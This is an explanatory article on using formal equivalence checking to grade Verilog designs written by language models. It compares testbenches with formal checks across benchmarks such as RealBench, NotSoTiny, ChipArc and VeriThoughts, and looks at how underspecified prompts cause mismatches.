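# Formal equivalence checking of language-model-generated hardware designs

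## Hardware descriptions, testbenches and reference designs

Formal equivalence checking is a method for proving that two descriptions of a digital circuit behave identically. A program analyses both descriptions mathematically and either proves that their outputs agree for every possible input or finds an input on which they disagree. Chip makers have relied on the method for decades, mostly to confirm that a design still behaves the same after it is translated from code into gates. More recently, researchers have applied it to circuit descriptions written by large language models, which can produce a plausible description in seconds, but someone still has to check whether it is correct.

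That decision is expensive in any chip project, because an error that reaches the factory can mean remaking the chip. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) puts verification at 60 to 70% of the cost and schedule of developing a chip.

### A small Verilog module

Engineers write circuits in hardware description languages. Verilog is the most widely used of them, and SystemVerilog is its extended successor. This module describes a counter that runs from 0 to 9 and then starts again:

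```verilog
module decade (
  input            clk, rst, en,
  output reg [3:0] count
);
  wire [3:0] next = (count == 4'd9) ? 4'd0 : count + 4'd1;

  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst)     count <= 4'd0;
    else if (en) count <= next;
endmodule
```

The names in the opening brackets are the ports, which connect the module to the rest of the chip. Three are one-bit inputs, and `count` is a four-bit output. The input `clk` is the clock, a signal that switches between 0 and 1 at a steady rate. The block that begins `always @(posedge clk)` makes `count` a register, which stores a value that can change only when the clock rises from 0 to 1. If the reset input `rst` is 1 at that moment, the register goes to 0. Otherwise it takes the value `next` if the enable input `en` is 1, and keeps its old value if `en` is 0. Before the first reset, the register's value is unknown, and a simulator shows it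 as X, which Verilog uses for bits that are unknown or left free.

The line that computes `next` is combinational logic, whose output depends only on its present inputs (here, the current value of `count`). The module as a whole is a sequential design. Because it contains a register, its output also depends on past inputs (here, the number of enabled ticks since the last reset). A description in terms of registers and the logic that computes their next values at each clock tick is at the register-transfer level, or RTL. Papers also use "RTL" for the code itself. All parts of the hardware operate at once, even though the code that describes it looks like a program that runs line by line.

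Before a chip can be manufactured, a synthesis tool must translate RTL such as `count + 4'd1` into a netlist, a network of simple gates and one-bit registers. Other tools then place the gates on the chip and route the wires. The netlist for even a small module is hard to read. *RTLLM* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of test problems for language models, reports 38 cells after synthesis for a counter much like this one and 2,435 for an arithmetic unit for a 32-bit processor.

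### How a testbench judges a design

Suppose someone asks a language model for this counter and the model returns the module above, but with `count` compared with 10 instead of 9. The code is valid Verilog and any synthesis tool will accept it, but the circuit counts from 0 to 10.

The usual way to catch such a slip is a testbench, a program that simulates a design on chosen inputs and checks its outputs. A testbench for the counter would hold `rst` at 1 for a tick, then set `en` to 1, let the clock run and compare `count` with the expected value after every tick. The testbench's author can work out the expected values in advance or get them from a reference design, a trusted design for the same job that the simulator runs on the same inputs. Papers often call the reference "golden". The design being tested, which the language model wrote, is the candidate.

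Whether the faulty counter passes depends on how long the testbench runs. A test of eight enabled ticks after the reset finds no error, but on the tenth, the reference returns to 0 and the candidate goes on to 10. Anyone testing a decade counter would know to run it past 9, but in a larger design the tester has to guess where the errors might be, because there are too many input sequences to try them all. Even this counter, with two free input bits per tick besides the clock, has more than a trillion possible input sequences of 20 ticks.

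Testbenches therefore check a design on only a sample of its possible inputs. Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023), in *VerilogEval*, combined hand-picked input patterns with random ones, running from a few hundred clock cycles for simple problems to several thousand for complex ones. Lu and colleagues concede that a design can pass all their test cases and still be wrong. Simulation nonetheless remains the main method of checking hardware in industry, according to Zheng and colleagues.

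### How an equivalence check judges a design

An equivalence check looks for any input, or any sequence of inputs, that could make the outputs of the reference and the candidate differ, rather than running a list of test inputs. The tool commonly joins the two designs into a miter, a circuit that feeds both the same inputs and signals any difference in their outputs. A SAT solver can often determine whether that signal can ever become 1. The solver is a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula, one built from true-or-false variables, true. It can also prove that no such values exist.

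An equivalence checker can return three verdicts. The first is a proof that the designs are equal. The second is a counterexample, which is an input or sequence of inputs on which they differ. For the faulty counter, that would be a reset followed by ten enabled ticks. The third is an inconclusive verdict, where the tool stops with neither and the candidate may still be right or wrong. Feng and Abraham (2021), in *Formal Equivalence Checking*, a set of lectures at the University of Texas, warn that a tool may crash or give up on a very complex module, and they single out multipliers as structures that may need a different technique.

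*Getting Started*, part of YosysHQ's documentation for the open-source equivalence checker EQY, contains a good example of the first two verdicts. The reference is NERV, a very simple processor with a separate circuit for each of six shift instructions, which move the bits of a number left or right. The second design replaces the six circuits with a single shared one. The instruction set requires the processor to read only the lowest five bits of the shift amount, but a bug deliberately added to the new circuit makes it read six. EQY split the processor into 44 parts and, in 18 seconds, failed to prove one of them equal. It also produced the failing case, a left shift in which the lowest five bits of the shift amount gave 2 and the lowest six gave 34. The correct result was hexadecimal 80000000, and the faulty circuit returned zero. After the correction, EQY proved the two processors equal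 in 21 seconds. A testbench that shifted only by amounts from 0 to 31 would have missed this bug however long it ran, because the sixth bit would always have been zero.

The text of the two designs need not be similar. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EquivFusion*, compared a bubble sort written in C++ with a hardware sorter that uses a different algorithm, bitonic sort. Their tool proved that the two always return the same sorted list. When they reversed the sorting order in the C++ version, the tool reported that the designs differed.

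In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) graded language models by both simulation and equivalence checking. They write that equivalence checking gives a stronger notion of correctness than simulation, but needs a golden design and more computation. If the golden design contains mistakes, a candidate proved equivalent to it contains them too.

### Where the practice comes from

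Equivalence checking developed alongside logic synthesis. In the early 1980s IBM introduced automatic logic synthesis for its mainframes, largely replacing gate design by hand. IBM still had to check that faults in the tools and engineers' frequent manual interventions had not changed what a circuit did. In the early 1990s it began to run the same kind of check on blocks with hand-designed transistor circuits, and the designers of later Alpha and Intel processors took a similar approach. From the mid-1990s, companies that sell chip-design software took over the technology.

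The reasons for checking equivalence have changed little. Greaves's Cambridge lecture notes, *Boolean Equivalence Checker*, give three reasons why RTL and netlist may differ: someone wrote one of them by hand, someone edited the synthesis tool's output, or the tool was faulty. Late manual edits are common and are called engineering change orders (ECOs). Synopsys, one of the two vendors whose tools appear below, adds the steps that reduce power consumption or insert circuitry for testing the finished chip. Each can subtly alter behaviour, and simulation detects the change only if the testbench exercises the altered part.

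In most of these uses, a tool or an engineer derived the second design from the first, so most registers still correspond and many names are unchanged. A language model instead writes its candidate from a description of the task, usually without access to the reference. The candidate may therefore use different registers and names, or deliver its result a clock cycle earlier or later. The industrial tools can still compare it with the reference, but the comparison often requires more preparation.

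### The main tools

The tools differ in how they treat registers. Logic equivalence checking (LEC) pairs the registers of the two designs and compares the combinational logic between them. It suits a netlist fresh from synthesis. Retiming, an optimisation that moves logic from one side of a register to the other, causes problems for LEC because the registers then no longer hold the same values. Sequential equivalence checking (SEC) does not need this pairing. In *Sequential Equivalence Check beyond Clock Gating Verification*, Feng, Chen and Li define two designs as sequentially equivalent if, from valid initial states and with the same inputs, they produce the same output on every clock cycle.

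| Tool | What it compares | Treatment of registers |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys Formality | RTL with a netlist, or one netlist with another | LEC |
| Cadence Conformal | Versions of a design at any stage from RTL to the final netlist | LEC |
| Cadence Jasper SEC App | Two RTL designs | SEC |
| EQY, built on Yosys (open source) | RTL with a netlist, or RTL before and after a rewrite | Pairs matching points, then proves each part, including its registers |
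| circt-lec (open source) | Two combinational circuits | None in its first version |

The vendors' documents show how closely the commercial tools fit the industrial job. Synopsys' *Formality Equivalence Checking and Interactive ECO* describes a mode that rechecks only the logic affected by a late edit, with a complete run at the end. Formality can also read a file in which the synthesis tool has recorded its own transformations, such as changed names and altered registers. No such file exists for a candidate from a language model. Cadence's *Conformal Equivalence Checker* extends the comparison to the netlist that engineers extract from the chip's final layout. Cadence's *Jasper SEC App* lists retiming and clock gating as changes that LEC cannot follow. Clock gating saves power by stopping the clock to idle registers. Synopsys also sells a sequential checker in its VC Formal package.

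Yosys is an open-source synthesis tool that Claire Wolf started in 2012, and EQY is the equivalence checker built on top of it. According to Engelhardt's *New Open Source Design Verification Tools from YosysHQ*, EQY finds wires with the same name in both designs, cuts the designs at those points and tries to prove each piece separately. If one proof method is inconclusive on a piece, EQY tries the next method the user has listed. The last tool in the table, circt-lec, is part of CIRCT, an open-source project that builds compilers for hardware. circt-lec began as a Google Summer of Code project in 2022, and its developer's *GSoC 2022 Final report* (2022) describes a basic checker that translates two circuits into Boolean equations and passes them to a solver.

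### Benchmarks and pass@k

Most published scores for AI-written Verilog come from three benchmarks that grade mainly by simulation. VerilogEval has 156 problems from HDLBits, a website for learning Verilog, and compares each candidate's simulated outputs with those of a reference solution. It began with code completion, and *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024) added tasks in which the model writes a module from a specification. RTLLM first appeared with 30 larger designs, from adders to a simplified processor, each with an English description, a testbench and a reference design written by a human engineer. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng et al., 2025) presents the third benchmark, CVDP, which has 783 problems in 13 categories, including writing RTL, writing testbenches and debugging.

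Language models give different answers to the same request, so a single attempt is a noisy measure. The usual score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled candidates is correct. Liu and colleagues compute it by drawing n candidates for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k candidates in which none passes, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share in which at least one passes. If two of five candidates pass, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. For k = 1 the formula gives the plain pass rate, here 2/5. A benchmark's score is the average pass@k over its problems.

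A simpler method treats 2/5 as the true chance of success and computes 1 − (3/5)², which gives 0.64. This method underestimates pass@k on average, so researchers prefer the formula that counts selections. With either method, a testbench that passes faulty designs inflates pass@k, because c counts every candidate that passed.

Scores on these benchmarks are now high. When CVDP appeared in June 2025, the best model reached a pass@1 of 34% on code generation. In November 2026, *Kolpona* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating AI agents, reported a pass@1 of 94.9% on the second version of VerilogEval, 92.0% on a later version of RTLLM and 59.0% on the CVDP category in which a model writes RTL from a specification. Systems that can revise their work score higher. *ChipArc* (2026) reports that 182 of 302 CVDP tasks passed on the first draft and 286 after repair. In *Agentic Hardware Design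 as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.3 reached 100% in several CVDP categories after multiple iterations.

With scores this close to the maximum, it matters whether a design that passes is correct. All three benchmarks have reference designs, so a grader could in principle check the same candidates for equivalence. For CVDP, an outsider would first have to supply a reference, because NVIDIA withholds the solutions from the public release to keep them out of models' training data (*GateTruth*, 2026).

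## Choosing between a testbench and an equivalence check

A testbench runs on almost any design that compiles and needs no proof engine, which helps explain why most benchmarks grade with one. How much a grader can trust the result depends largely on how rare the errors are. Suppose a block has two 32-bit inputs and no registers, and gives the wrong answer for exactly one pair of inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The probability that 1,000 random tests find the error is 1,000/2⁶⁴, or about 5 in 10¹⁷. Trying every pair would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

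An equivalence check covers the same input pairs without running them one at a time. The SAT solver works on a formula in which 64 variables represent the input bits, and a single step can rule out an enormous number of pairs. The check can still take a long time, but that time doesn't simply grow with the number of pairs.

Few real errors affect only one pair of inputs. If a design is wrong on a share p of its inputs, n random tests find the error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, 1,000 tests find the error 63% of the time. When the design fails exactly when its two 32-bit inputs are equal, p is 1/2³² and the chance drops to about 2 in 10 million. But a tester who thinks to try equal inputs will find that error on the first attempt.

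Testbenches such as VerilogEval's combine random inputs with hand-picked ones. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to grade candidate designs for 44 modules from processor projects and online coding platforms, with more than 1,000 random stimuli for each candidate. In early 2026 the best single models passed about 31% of these tasks at the first attempt. By November, *ChipArc* reported passing an average of 38 of the 43 tasks with valid test files.

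If a design passes 1,000 random tests, we can say with 95% confidence that it is wrong on less than about 0.3% of its inputs. For the block with two 32-bit inputs, though, 0.3% is about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ input pairs. Zheng and colleagues point out that an equivalence proof, by contrast, is not a statistical estimate.

Registers make a testbench more likely to miss an error, because the error may depend on when an input arrives. *ChipArc* describes a generated accelerator for RSA encryption that, after finishing a job, waited for its start signal to fall before it became idle. If a new one-cycle start pulse arrived during that wait, the circuit ignored it. The benchmark's testbench left several cycles between jobs, so it never produced this timing, and 24 further tests also missed the bug. A formal check over every legal input sequence up to a fixed length found it and returned a twelve-step counterexample.

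### What line coverage measures

Engineers commonly judge a testbench by its coverage. Line coverage is the share of lines of code that ran at least once in simulation. Low line coverage is a clear warning, since the tests cannot have found an error in code that never ran. Line coverage of 100% is much weaker evidence that the testbench is adequate.

A test can reach 100% line coverage of the decade counter without exposing its error. One tick with `rst` at 1 and one with `en` at 1 execute every line of the module, including the faulty comparison, but the count only reaches 1 and the error appears after 9. Line coverage records that a line ran, but not which values it ran with or whether anything compared the result with the right answer.

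Benchmarks usually measure coverage on the reference, but a candidate may contain a special case that the reference lacks. Inputs that run every line of the reference may never trigger that case.

Finer measures include branch coverage, which counts the paths taken at each decision; condition coverage, which checks whether each condition has been both true and false; and toggle coverage, which checks whether each bit has switched in both directions. Condition coverage would have flagged the two-tick test of the counter, because the comparison was never true. But a testbench with high coverage can still miss faults.

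*DVBench* (2026) measures both coverage and the detection of deliberate errors. It sets AI agents 95 verification tasks and runs each resulting testbench on ten mutants, which are copies of the correct design with a deliberate error added to each. One of the weaker agents reached at least 90% on all four coverage measures in 14 tasks but caught all ten mutants in 8, so at least six of its high-coverage testbenches missed a mutant. The best-scoring agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, caught all ten in 53 tasks but met the coverage thresholds in 35.

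### RealBench

The benchmark *RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives one indication of how much a testbench with full line coverage can miss in designs written by a language model. Its 60 single-module tasks and 4 complete-system tasks come from four open-source designs: an SD card controller, an AES encryption core, an AES decryption core and the Hummingbird E203 processor.

The modules average 241 lines of Verilog, compared with about 16 in VerilogEval. Their specifications, which the team wrote by hand, average 197 lines and include diagrams. If a module contains smaller modules, the grader supplies correct versions of them, so a mistake elsewhere cannot make the candidate fail.

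Jin and colleagues also wrote the testbenches by hand, adding inputs until the tests executed every line of each reference. Earlier benchmarks already averaged at least 96% line coverage, but Jin and colleagues found coverage as low as 59.1% in the worst case. The grader then uses Yosys to synthesise the candidate and the reference into netlists, and JasperGold, Cadence's formal verification tool, to check whether the netlists are equivalent.

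The table gives results for the module tasks at the first attempt, in per cent. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Passed the testbench | Passed the formal check | Passing designs lost at the formal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.4 | 4.4 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 8.8 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 3 |
| o1-preview | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

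No model produced a complete system that passed even the testbench. Jin and colleagues report that, depending on the model, 0 to 100% of the designs that passed the testbench failed the formal check, but both extremes rest on very few designs. They sampled o1-preview only once per task because of its cost, so its 13.3% pass rate represents eight designs, all of which passed both checks. The 100% figure is for CodeV, a small specialised model whose testbench score of 0.3% represents about four designs out of 1,200.

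Jin and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write designs for RTLLM v2, an older benchmark that expands RTLLM to 50 problems, and graded them with both the original testbenches and their own formal check. Of the designs that passed the testbench, 44.2% failed the formal check. GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate in simulation was 51.3%, so also requiring designs to pass the formal check would lower it to roughly 29%.

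These scores are now out of date. *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.0% on the module tasks for a system of cooperating agents that splits long specifications into smaller pieces. In the same comparison, an earlier multi-agent system, MAGE, scored 21.6%, and GPT-5 on its own 16.0%. *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.1% for its own model, which was trained on industrial code, and 33.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

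All of these later figures come from simulation. Lyu and colleagues, who include several of RealBench's creators, graded with the predefined testbenches, and Yang and colleagues report only syntax and functional scores. *iCoder-27B* (2026) used the open-source simulator Verilator but gave a score of zero to any design that triggered a compiler warning.

These papers have therefore dropped the formal step. This may be partly because JasperGold is a commercial tool. Their scores should be compared with the testbench column of the table, and readers cannot tell from the 63.1% how many of the designs are equivalent to their references.

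Some benchmarks include a formal step. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) follows each benchmark's official grading procedure. The procedure for ChipVerilog, a collection of larger design tasks, uses both a testbench and an equivalence check, while those for VerilogEval, RTLLM and CVDP use only a testbench.

### NotSoTiny

An equivalence check doesn't require commercial software. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, uses a Yosys script for the check. Its designs come from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme in which students, researchers and engineers can have small circuits manufactured by sharing space on a chip.

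The team collected 1,572 projects and discarded those with missing source files or tests. They merged the code of each remaining project into one file and turned a file with n modules into n tasks. Each task deletes the body of one module and leaves the others in place. The language model has to write the missing module.

The model is given no specification, so it must work out what the module does from the surrounding code. Removing near-duplicates left 3,062 tasks. A final filter kept only the 1,114 modules that the script could prove equivalent to themselves. These modules average 118 lines.

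Every Tiny Tapeout project came with a testbench, so Ghorab and colleagues first checked whether these testbenches were adequate for grading. They ran them on the output of three language models, and 95–97% of the designs that compiled passed. On CVDP, by contrast, more than half of the designs that compiled failed their testbenches. The high pass rate on Tiny Tapeout meant either that the models were very good at guessing missing modules or that the testbenches detected almost no errors.

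An audit suggested that the testbenches were weak. Their median coverage was about 67%, on a score that combines line, condition, branch, toggle and state-machine coverage. Testbenches check outputs with assertions, which fail the test if a given condition is false, and the median number of assertions was one. Only about 26% had both more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage.

Counting assertions in the source code is a crude measure of how much a testbench checks, because a single assertion inside a loop can check thousands of outputs. A 95% pass rate among designs that compile is stronger evidence that a testbench is weak, because it shows that the testbench adds very little to the compiler's own checks.

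The equivalence script gave different results. It tries to prove that the generated module is equivalent to the original, using induction over 30 clock cycles for modules with registers.

| Model | Compiled (%) | Proved equivalent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters | 86.8 | 23.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7 | 20.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 76.6 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 62.4 | 14.7 |

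If 95% of Qwen3-Coder's compiled designs passed their testbenches, about 82 of every 100 attempts would count as correct in simulation, while the script proved 23 of every 100 equivalent. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones would presumably do better on both measures, but the weakness of the testbenches doesn't depend on the models' age.

### Weak tests or strict references

These gaps may overstate how often simulation passes faulty designs. An equivalence check rejects a candidate that differs from its reference, even where the specification left the choice open. A tool may also fail to prove that two equivalent designs are equivalent.

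This doubt applies particularly to the 44.2%. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) notes that testbenches in VerilogEval and ChipBench get their expected outputs by simulating the reference, while those in RTLLM contain the expected behaviour themselves.

Jin and colleagues therefore applied a standard that the testbench did not use when they checked RTLLM designs against the reference. A design could produce every expected value and still differ from the reference in a case that the short RTLLM description does not specify. Jin and colleagues do not break down the failures by cause, so the 44.2% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of passing designs with real bugs, for that model and that benchmark.

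The gap between testbench and equivalence check results in RealBench is better evidence that testbenches miss errors. RealBench's specifications are far more detailed, and its testbenches follow VerilogEval's approach, so both checks probably compare the candidate with the same reference. Even so, 19% of the GPT-4o designs that passed the testbench failed the equivalence check, as did 16% of DeepSeek-V3's.

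NotSoTiny is at the other extreme. Its testbenches are plainly weak, and its equivalence check is demanding for a task without a specification. The surrounding code may never send a module certain inputs. A candidate that differs from the original only on those inputs would work in the finished chip, but the script would still count it as a failure. Only proofs count toward the score, so an equivalent candidate also counts against the model if the induction cannot settle the comparison. It is unknown how much of the gap of nearly 60 points comes from each cause.

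Someone has to read the differences to separate the causes. *ChipArc* started with 448 designs that had passed CVDP's testbenches and found something to compare 216 of them with, such as the original code or a second design that had also passed. A formal tool searched for any difference in the outputs within 20 cycles after reset. *ChipArc* discarded differences that came only from uninitialised registers, reproduced the rest in simulation and checked each one against the specification. It counted a design as wrong only if the error occurred on allowed inputs and at a time when the specification defined the output.

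At least 31 of the 448 designs were wrong. Comparing 216 of them with a reference exposed 28 (13%), and rerunning the testbenches with different random seeds exposed the other three. One of those three, a stopwatch, failed on 21 of 40 seeds and had passed the official run by luck. Some of the other errors were obvious. A network receiver flagged every valid packet as an error, and a processor core raised a fault on every store instruction whose address offset had bit 4 set.

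The 13% is a lower bound because the search stopped after 20 cycles and some comparisons gave no definite verdict. In three of the four sets, 71 comparisons gave a definite verdict, and 21 of those (30%) showed that the design was wrong. Both 13% and 30% are below 44.2%, but the models and benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison.

*ChipArc* also tested the testbenches with mutants, which were passing designs or references with one small change each. Formal checks identified the mutants whose behaviour had changed. CVDP's testbenches rejected 74% of those, and ChipBench's rejected 93%. The researchers sampled 40 of the mutants that the testbenches missed and found that 39 gave wrong outputs on legal inputs, so strict references do not explain the misses.

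Some CVDP testbenches had simple flaws, such as holding inputs steady for too many cycles, testing only one configuration or logging a mismatch without failing the design. Six could not fail any design, including one that compared its own Python model with itself. ChipBench's testbenches were stronger but uneven. For one processor component, the hand-picked cases and random stimuli together rejected only 35% of the mutants.

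Of the 39 ChipBench designs that had passed, the same comparison found one to be wrong. A simulation with good tests can therefore nearly match the result of a formal check, at least on modules of this size, but it is hard for a grader to know beforehand which tests are good.

Testbenches can also be too strict. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) examines six designs that its system failed to get past the RTLLM and VerilogEval testbenches. It attributes three of the failures to contradictions between the specification and the testbench. In another case, the specification allows the signal that marks an output as valid to come either in the cycle when the eighth input bit arrives or in the next one, but the testbench passes only designs that use the later cycle. An equivalence check against a reference with the later timing would also have wrongly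 rejected designs with the earlier timing.

### When simulation is the better choice

An equivalence check requires a reference design to compare the candidate against. If there isn't one, an engineer can still write a testbench from the specification and work out the expected outputs by hand. Missing references are common outside benchmarks, because engineers usually ask a language model to write a design when no such design exists. Even in the *ChipArc* study, which drew on an existing benchmark, more than half of the designs had no usable reference.

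Simulation also works better when more than one behaviour is acceptable. A testbench for a divider can wait for the signal that the result is ready and then check the result, whether the division took 10 cycles or 30. A plain equivalence check would report a difference if one design finished before the other.

In *RTL-BenchLS*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that includes both single modules and complete projects. Their module specifications fix details such as the reset conditions, so that each describes only one design. A specification for a whole project, however, may allow several valid designs. They therefore tell the AI agent exactly which configuration to build for project tasks, and they use testbenches mainly for these tasks.

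Design size is the remaining obstacle. Jin and colleagues found formal verification slow on large designs and called for more efficient methods. A grader can limit the search to a fixed number of cycles, but that gives up part of the advantage over simulation. A timer that goes wrong after 1,000 ticks will pass a 20-cycle check, though a simulator would reach the error almost at once. Some designs also have features that a given formal setup can't handle. In one part of the *ChipArc* study, 34 designs needed special treatment for reasons such as using two clocks or real-number arithmetic.

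However, simulation does not always take less work than equivalence checking. A good testbench takes skill to write and must be written anew for each design, whereas one equivalence script can serve thousands of modules that already have references. Wang and colleagues reuse existing testbenches and use equivalence checking for modules without one, which allowed them to include more than 9,000 modules that they had collected as bare code. They also run mutants through both the testbenches and the formal scripts before accepting a task, since a badly configured formal check can miss errors too.

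A grader with a reference can use both methods. Simulation takes little compute, so it can filter the candidates first, and the formal tool then checks only those that pass. *ChipArc* used this order when it optimised the RSA accelerator, and the system accepted a change only if it passed the final formal check.

Formal results can also improve the simulation. The ChipArc researchers used the counterexamples and other errors they had found to write short additional tests, between 3 and 39 cycles long. These tests caught 25 of 34 wrong CVDP designs, including three from a second run. Once a test is in the testbench, an ordinary simulator can run it on every later candidate.

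## Choosing the reference and writing a specification that fixes one behaviour

An equivalence check covers even the inputs that nobody considered when writing the task. If the task description leaves some behaviour open, a language model can follow it and still produce a design that differs from the reference. A mismatch therefore shows an error only if the specification defines all the behaviour that the check compares.

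Every peculiarity in the reference's behaviour has to appear in the specification, so a design with an unusual overflow flag or an extra cycle of delay needs a longer specification than one that follows common practice. Graders mostly take references from benchmark solutions or open-source projects instead of writing their own. If the code has no adequate specification, a person or another language model has to write one afterwards.

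### What a short prompt leaves open

Suppose a prompt asks for a decade counter with a reset and an enable input. In the counter shown earlier, the reset works whether or not the counter is enabled. Another engineer might let the enable input control everything, including the reset:

```verilog
// Design A: reset has priority
if (rst)     count <= 4'd0;
else if (en) count <= next;

// Design B: enable has priority
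if (en) begin
  if (rst) count <= 4'd0;
  else     count <= next;
end
```

If `count` is 7, `rst` is 1 and `en` is 0 when the clock rises, design A resets `count` to 0 and design B keeps it at 7. Both behaviours are sensible, and the prompt allows either. A testbench that keeps `en` at 1 during the reset passes both designs, but an equivalence check against design A fails design B.

Short prompts leave many such details open:

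| Detail | Two sensible choices | Input that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Reset style | Act at once (asynchronous), or wait for the next clock edge (synchronous) | A reset that arrives between clock edges |
| Reset priority | Reset overrides enable, or enable overrides reset | Reset while the enable input is 0 |
| Output latency | Result in the same cycle, or one cycle later | Almost any change of input |
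| Illegal inputs | A digit display goes blank, or shows an arbitrary pattern | A four-bit digit from 10 to 15 |
| Overflow | An 8-bit adder wraps around, or stops at 255 | 200 + 100, which gives 44 or 255 |
| Starting value | A register starts at 0, or is unknown until the reset | Any output before the first reset |

A specification that settles all of these is much longer than a typical prompt. RTL-BenchLS, the benchmark of modules and projects by Wang and colleagues, includes a serial-port receiver whose specification requires an asynchronous reset that is active when its signal is 0 and sets the stored data to hexadecimal FF. The specification also fixes the length of a received bit in clock cycles and gives a request to clear the error flag priority over a new error that occurs at the same time.

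### How often the question is at fault

In *VeriThoughts*, Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues (2025) describe a data set that provides the best evidence on how often a mismatch comes from the question rather than the code. They started with about 25,000 designs from MetRex, a public collection of Verilog that Yosys can synthesise. For each design, a Gemini model generated a question that the code would answer, and DeepSeek-R1 then generated new code from the question alone. Yosys compared the new code with the original over 50 time steps and labelled the pair as matching or mismatching. If a design contained several modules, every module had to match.

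The instructions to Gemini required the exact names of the module and its ports, because the check can't match up the two designs without them. They also required each question to leave the reader something to think about and not to include so much detail that someone could copy the code from it. This makes a better exercise, but it can lead Gemini to leave out details that the equivalence check will compare.

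The result was a training set of 20,173 examples and a test set of 291. A human expert audited 50 matching and 50 mismatching examples and found no errors in the matching ones. Among the mismatches, the question alone was wrong in 33 cases, the generated code alone in 8, and both in 9, so counting every mismatch as a coding error would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time.

It makes sense that matches are more reliable, because a faulty pair can match only if Gemini misdescribes the code and DeepSeek-R1 misreads the question in exactly the way that restores the original behaviour. Still, with no errors found in 50 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. A match also doesn't prove that the question was complete, since DeepSeek-R1 may have filled a gap with the same conventional choice as the original designer.

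One of the mismatches is a register called `dffrle_s`, which stores a value and has a reset input, `rst_l`, that is active at 0. The original code and DeepSeek-R1's answer begin their main blocks differently:

```verilog
// Reference: synchronous reset
always @(posedge clk)
  if (!rst_l) q <= 0;

// Candidate: asynchronous reset
always @(posedge clk or negedge rst_l)
  if (!rst_l) q <= 0;
```

If the register holds a 1 and `rst_l` falls to 0 between two clock edges, the candidate's output drops to 0 immediately, while the reference holds the 1 until the next rising clock edge. The question specified an asynchronous reset, so Gemini had misread the code and DeepSeek-R1 had implemented the reset as specified. Another question, about a three-bit counter, described the reset as synchronous in one sentence and asynchronous in the list of inputs.

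Omissions also cause mismatches. In one design, data passes through two shift registers of 256 bits each. The question specified configurable lengths but did not mention 256. DeepSeek-R1 used a default length of 1, so a bit came out after 2 clock ticks instead of 513.

### Training on matching and mismatching examples

If most mismatches come from wrong questions, a mismatching example may still contain a good answer to the question as written. Yubeaton and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, on different subsets of about 10,000 examples each. They trained some copies to produce DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before the code and others to write the code directly. The table gives pass@1 in per cent on the VeriThoughts test set, which uses equivalence checking, and on VerilogEval, which uses simulation.

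| Examples | Code to learn | VeriThoughts, with reasoning | VerilogEval, with reasoning | VeriThoughts, code only | VerilogEval, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Reference | 75.5 | 34.6 | 49.0 | 21.9 |
| Mismatching | Reference | 51.0 | 37.2 | 44.9 | 19.8 |
| Mismatching | DeepSeek-R1's answer | 82.8 | 37.3 | 51.0 | 37.9 |

Training on examples where DeepSeek-R1's code did not match the reference, with the reference as the code to learn, gave much worse results on VeriThoughts, mainly for models that also learned the reasoning. Without the reasoning, scores fell by only about 4 points. The reasoning probably hurt because it led to DeepSeek-R1's code, while the model had to learn to write the reference code.

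When the training code was DeepSeek-R1's own answer, mismatching examples gave better results than matching ones on both benchmarks, so discarding every mismatch would have lost useful training data. Yubeaton and colleagues suggest two reasons, which the experiment can't separate: the answers usually fit their questions, and the mismatching designs were harder. Reference code for the mismatching designs was typically about 50 lines long, compared with 24 for the matching ones, and more of the mismatching designs contained registers.

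The VerilogEval results are harder to interpret because the team's limit of 1,024 tokens (units of text) per answer may have cut off some of the longer reasoning. The limit on VeriThoughts was 16,384 tokens.

### Flawed tasks in established benchmarks

Established benchmarks also contain tasks that don't fix the expected behaviour, though fewer of them. In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several language models on VerilogEval, RTLLM and CVDP and collected the tasks that every model failed. An AI agent compared the generated code with the reference, then checked whether the code followed the description. If it did, the agent looked for a conflict between the description and the testbench. Engineers verified each flaw the agent reported.

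In the second version of VerilogEval, every model failed the same 18 of 156 tasks, and 8 of those 18 were flawed. In RTLLM, every model failed the same 8 of 50 tasks, and 5 of those 8 were flawed. In the CVDP category in which a model writes RTL from a specification, every model failed the same 28 of 77 tasks, and 5 of those 28 were flawed.

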